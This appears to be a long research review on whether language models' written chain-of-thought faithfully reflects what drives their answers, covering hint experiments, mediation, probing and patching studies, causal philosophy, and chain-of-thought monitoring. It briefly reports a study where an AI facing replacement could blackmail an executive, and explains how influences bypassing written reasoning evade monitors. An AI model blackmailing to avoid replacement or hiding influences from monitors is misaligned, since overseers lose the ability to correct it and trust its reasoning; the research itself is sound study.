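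Zaman and Srivastava measured both routes using written reasoning that contained no hint-related words. They paired the hinted prompt with the reasoning written for the unhinted one, and vice versa, to estimate the hint's natural direct effect and its natural indirect, or mediated, effect, averaged over many questions. With the professor's hint, the mediated effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the mediated effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA, so the main route can differ between models even when the hint is the same.

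The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, and the mediated effect for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the answer away, so a model can adopt it and justify it afterwards, whereas the squares are subtle enough for the reasoning to influence the answer. Accidental changes in answers could also explain part of the result for the squares. On ARC-Easy, the squares moved only 3 to 4 per cent of answers to the hinted option, and Chua and Evans found that models switch answers 1 to 5 per cent of the time anyway. If any small change to the prompt leads a model to write different reasoning, and the answer follows from that reasoning, the effect will be mediated even if the model didn't use the squares as a hint.

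Two larger models gave similar results with the professor's hint. The mediated effect was above zero for Llama-3.3-70B on both datasets tested, and for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, on StrategyQA. Qwen's OpenbookQA texts were unusable because they all contained hint-related words.

With the metadata hint, however, Qwen's mediated effect was negative on both datasets. The reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the reasoning it wrote without the hint. If Qwen still gave the hinted answer in these cases, the direct effect must have outweighed the negative mediated effect.

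Both effects start from the unhinted run, so they leave out the joint part. Zaman and Srivastava could compute it with one more run per question that pairs the hinted prompt with the hinted text.

A second problem is that the texts they print end by naming an answer. If the swapped texts kept these endings, the model may have just repeated that answer, and we could learn little from the mediated effect about whether the earlier steps mattered.

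### Removing the text

Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the hinted text with an ellipsis while leaving the hint in the prompt. If the answer changed, they counted the text as having contributed to the original answer. The table shows how often the answer changed on StrategyQA when the judge had found no acknowledgement of the hint. It omits Llama-3-8B, which mostly produced empty or degenerate texts.

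| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18% | 39% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 0% | 34% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 12% | 0% | 47% |

Three of the four models never needed the written reasoning in order to follow the metadata hint, which is consistent with that hint's large direct effects. Gemma's result with the professor hint is more surprising, because its mediated effect on StrategyQA was above zero, yet the ellipsis changed none of its 83 answers.

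Both results can be true because the tests start from different runs. The mediated effect starts from a run without the hint and measures whether the hinted text alone can make B more likely. The ellipsis test starts from a run with the hint and checks whether the model still answers B once the text is removed. In Weinberger's terms, the text's effect was sufficient to shift the probability but not necessary for the answer, because the hint could produce B alone. This is the simplest explanation, but it isn't certain, because the two tests used slightly different samples and a probability can fall without changing the answer.

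In another test, Zaman and Srivastava trained a model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then asked the question again without letting it write any reasoning. They counted a reasoning text as faithful if forgetting at least one of its steps changed the answer. With the professor's hint on OpenbookQA, 32 of 34 texts from Llama-3.2-3B passed, compared with 25 of 191 (13 per cent) from Gemma. Forgetting a step also changed about 3 per cent of Gemma's answers to other questions. At that rate, a text with five steps would have a 14 per cent chance of passing even if its steps had no bearing on the answer, so Gemma's result may be accidental.

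Llama's result is too high to be accidental, but it doesn't show that the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning, because in this test the model answers without writing any. A pass means that the knowledge behind a written step also supports the model's immediate answer, as one would expect if the reasoning and the answer had a common source.

### Repeated sampling and the judge

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many silent texts are incomplete, not unfaithful, because a short text can't include every influence. To test this, they generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses with the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint. If c of n such responses acknowledge it, the estimate for a question is

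1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's hint, the average for Gemma was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, most models improved little however many responses they wrote.

This is weak evidence for incompleteness. If each response had an independent 13 per cent chance of acknowledging the hint, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one of 16 did. The curve may show only that Gemma sometimes mentions professors. Drawing more samples doesn't give any single response more room, and an acknowledgement in one response is little evidence of what produced the answer in another. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random acknowledgement would grow similarly for every type of hint. But even if acknowledgement were random, the curve would be nearly flat for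 a hint that models almost never acknowledge.

The labels in these tests came from a fairly poor automated judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b. It agreed with human readers on 80 of 100 cases, but only 5 of the 14 texts it marked as acknowledging the hint really did so (36 per cent precision), and it missed 11 of the 16 that did (31 per cent recall). Because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel, the overall share of texts labelled as not acknowledging the hint is probably about right, even though the label on any single text is unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and forgetting tests using only texts without hint-related words, the results hardly changed.

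### Continuing hinted reasoning without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, divided hinted texts into sentences to find where the hint's influence enters. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek, and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model answered each question 100 times with a professor's hint favouring a wrong option and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong option more frequent by over 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one response that gave the hinted answer but didn't mention the hint. They then did the following for every sentence in it:

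1. Cut the reasoning off after that sentence.
2. Place the part up to the cut after the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.

As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the reasoning, the hinted answer became more frequent, usually through a gradual rise rather than a jump at one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt included the hint.

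This experiment partly avoids the problem of copied conclusions, because a model given only the first few sentences of a text usually hasn't seen a final answer to repeat. If those sentences still make B more likely, they must do so through what the model writes next.

However, Macar and colleagues chose texts that ended in the hinted answer, and a model's support for B would probably grow over the course of any text that ends in B. Suppose a model chooses B 20 per cent of the time without the hint and 40 per cent with it. About half of the hinted texts that end in B might then have ended there anyway. Attributing the growing support to the hint would require comparing these texts with unhinted texts that also ended in B. The lower frequency of "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed the writing, because it comes from a comparison of hinted and unhinted responses. The experiment also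 does not estimate the effect of the direct route, which would require placing unhinted reasoning after the hinted prompt.

Zaman and Srivastava found signs of the hint inside models that were writing text that never mentioned it. They used the logit lens, a method that converts a component's output partway through the network into word scores, as if it came from the last layer. Words such as "Stanford" and "professor" scored highly at the start of numbered steps and near words like "however". This fits the idea of repeated nudges, but the method can't show that these internal signals affected what the model wrote.

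*Thought Branches* also covers the apparent sex and ethnicity of a job applicant, an influence that models almost never mention. Qwen3-8B read the same résumés under different names and decided whether to offer an interview. For eight résumés, Macar and colleagues compared the decisions for Black women and white men, and estimated how much of the difference was associated with the kinds of sentence in the reasoning. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five résumés. This estimate comes from a regression, and no texts were swapped. If the name led to an early decision that produced both the sentences and the verdict, the regression would still attribute the difference to the sentences.

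*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the beginning of the model's own reasoning and leaves the question unchanged. It then checks whether something that normally appears in the answer goes missing, and asks the model about the change. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models didn't report its influence. This supports the link from the written reasoning to the answer, but not the earlier link from a hint in the prompt to the written reasoning.

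### Answers settled before the text

Reasoning that gradually builds a case for B could still come from a decision made before the first sentence. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such decisions in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's residual stream just before the reasoning began, and averaged it separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction in the residual stream. They could predict the model's answer to a new question from how well its residual stream lined up with that direction.

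They report the accuracy of this prediction as an AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.9 in all but one combination of model and task on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on this task, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. The models apparently worked out more of these answers while writing.

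A direction could predict the final answer just by registering whether a sentence about sports sounds plausible, even if the model hasn't decided on an answer. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the models along this direction while they responded, which changed more answers than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. In one example, the model wrote the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the answer that followed from it. In other cases, a model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

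The first kind of response suggests that the push worked through the text, and the second suggests that it bypassed the text. The same internal change can apparently work either way. But the push continued throughout the response, including when the model gave its answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made beforehand. In a reasoning model, such pushes rarely changed the answer.

The same paper has an example of text that models don't need but will follow. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when Cox and colleagues supplied misleading reasoning instead, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A researcher could conclude from the first experiment alone that these models ignore their reasoning, or from the second alone that they depend on it.

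*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found early signs that two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had decided whether to use a software tool. Before the first word of reasoning, a simple probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. This prediction agreed with one made at the end of the reasoning over 80 per cent of the time. Predictions made partway through were noticeably less accurate, so the reasoning may have reopened the question in some cases.

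Pushing the models towards or away from using a tool changed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions at the strongest settings. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play the song. When pushed towards using the tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A push of similar size in an unrelated direction changed no decisions.

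The push usually had more effect on Qwen when the model could reason in writing. On one benchmark, it led the model to use a tool in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without. This difference would have no obvious explanation if the early decision affected the output only by bypassing the written reasoning. The reasoning may have amplified the push, but the push also had more words to act on when the response was longer.

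In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five models and four datasets to compare the features active when a model answers immediately with those active when it answers after reasoning. They removed the shared features while the model answered immediately and measured how far the probability of its answer fell. Removing these features had almost as much effect as removing the same number of the most active ones, while removing randomly chosen others had almost none. The shared features also mattered when the model answered after reasoning, though the written reasoning didn't always mention the concepts they represented.

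Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, because the reasoning and the direct answer rely on the same concepts. But a large drop would also occur if the model had settled on its answer before reasoning. They included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes every case where the written reasoning changed the answer. The results also don't show that the model bypassed the written reasoning, since the features active after reasoning could have come from that text.

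### Evidence that models bypass their text

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measure reliance on reasoning by patching. At one layer, they replace the internal states at the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning, and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. They then do the same at randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. Apart from adjustments for very small values, their CoT Mediation Index is

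CMI = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) ÷ (reasoning drop + control drop)

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. An index of zero means the reasoning tokens mattered no more than other tokens at that layer.

Averaged over layers, the index on StrategyQA was 0.082 for a small Phi-4 model trained for reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger standard Phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it was almost zero throughout. On 20 school math problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, an older model, ranged from zero (on five problems) to 0.868.

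These results are weak evidence of bypass. On StrategyQA, the "reasoning" consisted of facts and sub-questions from the dataset rather than text the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, it was only the phrase "Let's think step by step", so there was no reasoning to bypass. The tests used only 10 to 20 questions per dataset and included no hints. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also point out that a model can read the reasoning at an early layer and move the information to other tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens at a later layer would then have no effect, even if the answer depended on them.

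*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by using tasks where an intermediate structure determines exactly what the answer should be. In one task, a model marks items in a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the points for the true items add up to a grade. The researchers then edit some of the items and have the model give the grade again. If the model relies on the rubric, the grade should change to the new total.

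They tested 12 models on four such tasks. The table shows the share of cases in which Qwen-3 32B, with its long reasoning mode off, made a decision that matched the structure.

| Task and structure | Before the edit | Both before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers with a rubric | 85% | 75% |
| Checking claims with a list of sub-questions | 85% | 50% |
| Checking statements against a table with a query | 57% | 47% |
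| Predicting a program's output with a step-by-step trace | 66% | 24% |

The gap between the two columns averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points across all the models on three of the four tasks. The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues conclude that the structures influence decisions but don't reliably determine them.

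Some of the failures may have happened because the model had trouble working out the new answer. When the model could pass its structure to a program that computed the decision, most gaps fell below 3 points. But the model then only had to copy the edited structure, so this result shows that it could read the edit, not that its own decisions would have relied on it.

The programming task is the clearest case of bypass. Larger Qwen models were better at predicting outputs but worse at following an edited trace, with a gap of 58 points for the largest. Difficulty with the calculation can't easily explain this. The original program was still in the prompt, so the models probably worked out the answer from it. That is a sensible response to a trace that contradicts the program, but it means the trace didn't determine the answer.

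### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how large an effect must be to count. In the invented professor case, Zaman and Srivastava would report a mediated effect of 0.30, but this raises the probability of B only to 0.40. If A is the only other option, the model would still usually choose A, so the same text would fail a test like the one Somov and colleagues use, which requires the final decision to change.

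The kind of edit matters too. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which an AI system faces replacement and can blackmail the executive responsible. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model itself might have written at that point had much larger effects, and some reduced the rate to zero. Tests that use an altered rubric or an ellipsis may therefore understate how much a model relies on the text it would normally write.

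Tasks differ in whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. In the study by Somov and colleagues, models checked claims with 82 per cent accuracy without an intermediate structure, so they had another way to reach a verdict when someone changed the sub-questions. On the logic problems used by Cox and colleagues, the early prediction was weaker and the written reasoning was more useful. The type of hint may matter for a similar reason. A model can copy an answer from metadata without reasoning, but a less explicit hint may have to change what the model considers.

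These differences don't explain everything. Gemma and Llama-3-8B were given the same professor's hint on the same OpenbookQA questions, but the direct effect was larger in one and the mediated effect in the other. Qwen-3-32B's negative mediated effect under the metadata hint is also unexplained. Keeping only texts without hint-related words may have selected cases in which Qwen's reasoning supported its original answer but its final answer changed. It is unclear why Qwen3-4B had a mediation index of zero on StrategyQA, when written reasoning made it easier to push towards using a tool. The supplied text in the first experiment may account for this, but nobody has repeated that experiment with reasoning the model wrote itself.

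The studies of early decisions described here didn't test hints, and neither Zaman and Srivastava nor Macar and colleagues tested for a decision before the text. To test both together, a researcher could look for the hinted answer in the model's internal state just before it starts writing. They could then hold that part of the state at the value it has without the hint, in one run only while the model writes its reasoning and in another only while it answers. If the hinted answer disappears only in the first run, the early decision worked through the text. If it disappears only in the second, the decision worked around the text.

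## How the choice changes the verdict on a stated reason

Even if these experiments showed that the professor's hint worked entirely through the written reasoning, people could still disagree about whether the response that never mentions the professor was faithful. Faithfulness is usually defined as a match with the model's true reasoning process, which doesn't specify a pathway. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. They found no standard answer, only tests for properties that various researchers thought a good interpretation should have.

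Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, which they report without defending:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Each assumption affects the dispute about routes. Suppose one model follows hints through its written reasoning and another follows them directly, but they give the same answer to every prompt. If models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, the route can't matter. If similar decisions require similar reasoning, a hint whose direct and mediated effects cancel can't have changed the reasoning much, even if the model wrote a long rebuttal only when it saw the hint. And if the parts of the input contribute independently,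 two hints in the same prompt can't reinforce each other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation's quality. Hint tests mostly meet this standard, because they use the changed answer to establish the hint's effect. But a judge deciding whether the reasoning "depends on" the hint may partly be judging how convincing the reasoning sounds.

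A chain of thought still needs such tests, even though the model appears to write out its reasoning directly. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against trusting any method just because it seems to show the model's reasoning. Researchers had claimed that attention did so, and later experiments cast doubt on that claim.

### Three faults in a stated reason

An attribution is false if the factor it names had no effect on the answer. For example, a model might write that it chose B because of the professor, although it picks B just as often without the professor's sentence. Presenting a fact about the Hohokam as decisive is also a false attribution if the fact made no difference, even if it is true. A researcher can find false attributions by changing whatever is cited as the reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of this kind.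 The test builds a changed prompt from the factors that a chain of thought presents as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves on the original and changed prompts as the chain of thought implies.

An omission leaves out something that affected the answer, as when the silent response doesn't mention the professor. To find an omission, a researcher must already suspect an influence that the text doesn't mention. Hint tests solve this by planting the influence.

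An idle reason correctly states what produced the answer, but writing it down did not help produce that answer. For example, "I'm going with the professor" can be accurate even if the model would have answered B without writing anything first. To test whether the writing affected the answer, a researcher deletes or changes the text and leaves the prompt alone. *CASE* replaces the text with an ellipsis and also uses early answering, in which the model answers before its first sentence, after the first, after the first two and so on. *CASE* then compares these answers with the one the model gives after the full text. If the answer is the same from the start, the text counts as less faithful.

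Whether it's a fault for a stated reason to play no part in producing the output depends on the text's purpose. Such a text can still describe what happened, as a witness statement does for an accident. But a developer who hopes to control a model by correcting its reasoning can't use it, however accurate it is, because changing the text wouldn't change the output.

Because a response can have one of these faults without the others, two sound tests can give opposite results. Young cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness disagreed on the same data. Some of that disagreement may come from bad measures, but some is expected if they detect different faults.

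### When is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that silent texts may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a transformer's computation is spread over many components and any linear account of it must lose information. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that any interpretation is an approximation, so someone can always find inputs where it departs from the model's actual process. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

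Every account leaves something out, but this doesn't excuse any particular omission, and mentioning the professor would take only one short sentence. A better test is whether the omission would lead a reader to a false conclusion. If a comma raised the probability of B from 0.89 to 0.90, a reader who didn't know about it could still predict the model's answers well, but one who didn't know about the professor would usually be wrong about what the model would have answered without him.

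By this test, leaving out the professor can be harmless for one purpose and misleading for another. A reader who only wants to check the model's argument needs the claim about the Hohokam, which the silent response includes. But the response can mislead a reader who wants to know what the model would have answered without the hint, because it doesn't mention the professor.

### Five cases

The four views lead to different verdicts even when everyone agrees on the measurements. The numbers below are invented probabilities of B for each pairing of prompt and text. A and B are the only options, and "hinted text" means the text the model writes when the prompt includes the hint.

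| Case | No hint, unhinted text | Hint, unhinted text | No hint, hinted text | Hint, hinted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An unmentioned hint acts only through the text | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2. An unmentioned hint acts only around the text | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3. The text mentions the hint, but deleting the text changes nothing | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4. An unmentioned hint needs both routes together | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
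| 5. An unmentioned hint has two effects that cancel | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In cases 1, 2 and 4, the model writes that the Hohokam built temple mounds and answers B. In case 3, it writes that the professor is an expert and probably right, and answers B. In case 5, it writes an argument for A and answers A.

| Case | Whole influence | Direct route only | Intermediate step | Consideration |
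|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Through the text | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful, unless the model weighed the professor's opinion |
| 2. Around the text | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| 3. Mentioned, text not needed | Faithful | Faithful | Unfaithful, unless a matching step occurred inside the network | Faithful only if the model weighed the opinion |
| 4. Both needed | Unfaithful | Depends on the starting run | Incomplete | Incomplete if the model weighed the opinion |
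| 5. Effects cancel | Faithful | Incomplete | Faithful | Incomplete if the model weighed the opinion |

When the hint acts only through the text, it still accounts for the whole rise of 0.80, so on the whole-influence view the response leaves out the main reason. A reader can't learn from it why the model made this mistake about the Hohokam. On the direct-only view the response omits nothing, because the hint has no effect when the text stays the same. On the intermediate-step view it also omits nothing, because the answer depended on the claim, which the response states. If the professor's sentence only made the model more likely to write the claim, the claim is also the one consideration the model relied on. But the model may have accepted a doubtful claim because an expert seemed to agree with it, in which case the expert's opinion was also a consideration, and the response omits it.

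**Around the text.** The response is unfaithful on every view. Replacing the unhinted text with the hinted text doesn't change the answer, so the claim about the Hohokam didn't produce it. If the model weighed the professor's opinion, the response omits its reason. If the model copied a letter, it had no reason, but the response gives one. (A defender of the intermediate-step view could make an exception if the same claim had helped produce the answer inside the network before the model wrote it down.) Evidence of a bypass is especially useful because the views otherwise agree, so an evaluator who finds one can call the response unfaithful without first deciding what counts as a reason.

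**Mentioned, but the text isn't needed.** The probabilities are the same as for the unmentioned bypass, and only the content of the text differs. The response is now faithful on the whole-influence and direct-only views, because the professor did produce the answer and the response credits him. On the intermediate-step view, the written step can't be the reason, because it had no effect on the answer. These verdicts don't settle whether the model took the professor to be "probably right", which a researcher could test by describing him as usually wrong.

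The ellipsis and early-answering checks in *CASE* would count this response against the model and give a better score to a model that invented a fact about the Hohokam and then relied on it. Someone who wants models to be open about their influences would want those scores reversed. The checks make more sense for someone who wants the text to control the answer.

Deleting the text also doesn't show whether it is idle or a backup that could have produced B on its own. Placing the text after the unhinted prompt tests this. The result in the table is 0.10, so the text is idle.

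The hint and the hinted text affect the answer only when both are present, so the direct-only verdict depends on which run the comparison starts from. The hint's direct effect is zero starting from the unhinted run, which makes omitting it harmless, but 0.80 starting from the hinted run, which means the response omits a large direct influence. On the intermediate-step view, the claim is part of the reason, but so is whatever the hint did outside the text, which the response omits. On the consideration view, the verdict depends on what the hint did there. The professor's opinion may have been a second piece of evidence that the model needed before it accepted B. Or the hint may have made the model less critical of any argument for B, in which case the claim was its only consideration.

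**Effects that cancel.** The hint pushes the model directly towards B but also leads it to write a case for A, and the total effect is zero. Leaving the hint out is therefore faithful on the simplest version of the whole-influence view, but unfaithful on a version that counts any influence that makes a difference along some route. On the direct-only view, the response is at least incomplete, because the hint pushes the answer towards B by 0.30. On the intermediate-step view, the response is faithful, because the written case for A moved the answer towards A. If the model had weighed the professor's opinion and found it unconvincing, the response would have left out the main consideration for B. Many readers would expect a fair account to include it, even though it isn't a reason for A.

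In this case the model also answers B half the time, after the same argument for A. Hitchcock imagines a woman, Betty, who takes birth-control pills and develops thrombosis, and asks whether she developed it because of the pills or despite them. The natural answer is both. Likewise, the model answered B because of the hint's direct effect and despite the text that the hint led it to write. A reader can at least see that something is wrong without any experiment, because the argument and the answer don't match.

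### Different questions need different measures

Hitchcock concludes from such examples that there is no single causal relation for a theory to capture. He accepts that causal facts are objective, but denies that, once these facts are known, there must be a further fact about whether one event stands in *the* causal relation to another.

In Hitchcock's first example, two assassins are about to kill a man. Captain shouts "fire!", Assistant shoots, and the victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Without the order, Assistant would not have shot and the victim would have lived anyway. Once the shot was coming, though, he survived only because he had heard the order. Everyone agrees on these facts, but when Hitchcock asked colleagues whether the order caused the victim to survive, many had no clear opinion and the rest were evenly split. Some changed their minds when he told the events in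 a different sequence. He argues that the answer doesn't matter, because we already understand why the victim survived and Captain deserves no praise either way.

Hitchcock acknowledges that disagreement alone doesn't prove there is no fact to disagree about. His case is stronger where he can show that two people need different causal facts. Carla, who could easily become pregnant, refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. This is a mistake, because her overall risk of thrombosis is higher without the pill. She needs to know the total effect. If someone asks the manufacturer for a safer pill, the manufacturer can't reply that the pill already prevents thrombosis by preventing pregnancy. It needs to know the effect that bypasses pregnancy, which it might be able to remove.

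Pearl draws a similar distinction between descriptive and prescriptive questions and gives practical cases. To predict what would happen if it hid a decision from a competitor, a firm needs the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. It needs the natural indirect effect if it wants to bluff the competitor into believing in a decision it hasn't taken. A developer could do something close to this bluff with a language model by letting it see the whole prompt while it reasons, then removing the professor's sentence before it answers. The natural indirect effect predicts how much influence the sentence would still have, which is 0.30 in the original professor case.

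Applied to stated reasons, pluralism means choosing the measure that answers the question somebody has.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| What will the model do if the prompt changes? | The total effect of that change |
| Could a reader catch a bad influence? | The hint's effect while the text stays the same, and whether a reader notices a problem in the text |
| Does the model use a forbidden factor? | The factor's effect along every disallowed path |
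| Who or what is responsible? | What made a difference in the actual run, and how the model used it |

Predicting behaviour requires the total effect, either averaged over many questions or for a single question. Hitchcock describes a rare gene that protects its carriers from the harm of smoking, so that they are slightly more likely to get lung cancer if they don't smoke. Smoking still causes cancer on average, and that average effect predicts whether a tobacco tax would reduce cancer rates, but it would mislead a carrier. Similarly, a developer who plans to strip experts' opinions from all prompts needs the average effect of such opinions, while a student who pasted in one teacher's guess needs the effect on that question.

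A bad influence can be hard to catch even when its whole effect goes through the text. Macar and colleagues distinguish a hint that leads to highly illogical reasoning, which a model without the hint would immediately recognise as flawed, from a subtle bias that accumulates mostly silently. A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads the reasoning, should catch the first. But a bias that makes a model slightly less likely to reconsider may not produce any flawed sentence for the monitor to find. A direct effect of zero shows that the influence went through the text, but the evaluator still has to test whether a reader notices it.

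To test whether a forbidden factor influences a model's decision, an evaluator should change the factor and let the model write new reasoning. Suppose a model rates job applicants, and a woman's name leads it to write that the applicant lacks leadership experience, when it writes no such thing about a man with the same résumé. If the evaluator keeps that sentence and changes only the name, the decision may stay the same and the model will appear fair. Keeping the résumé fixed but not the reasoning also tests for the name's influence through the text, which anyone who forbids its direct influence would forbid too.

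Someone who plants a false expert opinion to get a wrong answer is responsible for the result whether the opinion influenced the model's reasoning or bypassed it. If two people plant such opinions and either opinion would have been enough, both people are responsible, even though removing one opinion wouldn't change the answer. The pathway does matter to the developer, because the two cases need different fixes. A model that trusts a supposed expert too much has made a recognisable error of judgement, while one that copies any letter it sees has a more basic defect.

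Pluralism resolves much of the dispute among the whole-influence, direct-only and intermediate-step views, because all three can accept the same measurements and use them for different purposes. It resolves less of the dispute with the view that a reason must work as a consideration. Davidson's unnerved climber and one who lets go deliberately could match on every effect size, so choosing a different causal measure wouldn't distinguish them. Whether a model treated an opinion as evidence is a separate fact about the model that takes further experiments to establish.

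### Choosing the measure in advance

If the question determines the measure, an evaluator could look at the results first and then pick the question that gives the verdict they prefer. In the original professor case, a company could correctly report that written reasoning carried three quarters of the hint's influence in its own model, then count the other way and report, also correctly, three eighths for a rival with identical results.

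Researchers can do a milder version of this in good faith. When the attention-blocking measure of necessity in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* ranked two models differently from the judges, Jia and colleagues called it unreliable on its own and made the sensitivity measures their primary ones. That is a reasonable way to calibrate a new measure, and they report the failure openly. But choosing measures this way in order to compare the two models would determine the result in advance.

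The best reply is to fix the question, the baseline and the graph before running the experiment, much as medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial. Once these are fixed, the evaluator can't choose the size of the effect. A company could still choose a convenient question, so it should also publish all four cells. Readers with a different question can then calculate the total, direct or mediated effect themselves.

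A report on faithfulness should state:

- the question it answers, and which of the three faults it tested for
- the influence, and exactly what replaced it in the baseline prompt
- the mediator, and which parts of the model stayed fixed or recomputed
- whether the comparison started from the run with the influence or the one without it
- what replaced the original text, such as an ellipsis or the text from an unhinted run
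- the results for all four pairings, with their spread across questions, since an average can hide effects that cancel
- how the researchers selected cases, and how often answers changed by chance
- what counted as mentioning the influence, how accurate the judge was, and whether it read the full reasoning or a summary

For the original professor case, the main result would be the four probabilities, along with the text's omission of the professor. Without needing to call the text "faithful", someone trying to predict the model's answers would learn that the text is a poor guide, and someone asking whether the reasoning mattered would learn that it did.

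### When models need less written reasoning

These distinctions matter most to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend checking that reasoning for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They say that this method, like every other known method, misses some misbehaviour, and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile.

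A monitor can tolerate some responses that fail a hint test. If a planted instruction leads a model to write a harmful plan and then follow it, the monitor can stop the plan without knowing where it came from. The dangerous case, which fails on all four views, is when the influence bypasses the text. A monitor can also learn from idle text if it is accurate, but then it relies on the model continuing to report accurately, since the model could write something else and still act the same way.

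The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

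Part of the cause is pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity after pretraining to better reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. If the link holds, developers will weaken this kind of monitoring just by making better models, without anyone trying to hide anything.

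A model may use what it writes even when it could solve the problem without writing. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for how easy a model is to monitor. But if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, at least some of the work has to go through the text, where a monitor may see it. As models improve, fewer tasks require writing, so this protection applies less often.

Even on those tasks, the protection covers only the part of the work that the model has to write out. A model might need pages of working to plan a complicated project, but hardly any computation to favour the supplier named in its instructions. The plan would depend on the working, so the text would pass a deletion test, but the preference could still affect the choice of supplier directly. To detect this, an evaluator would have to change the supplier's name in the instructions while keeping the working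 fixed, and then change it again while letting the model write new working.
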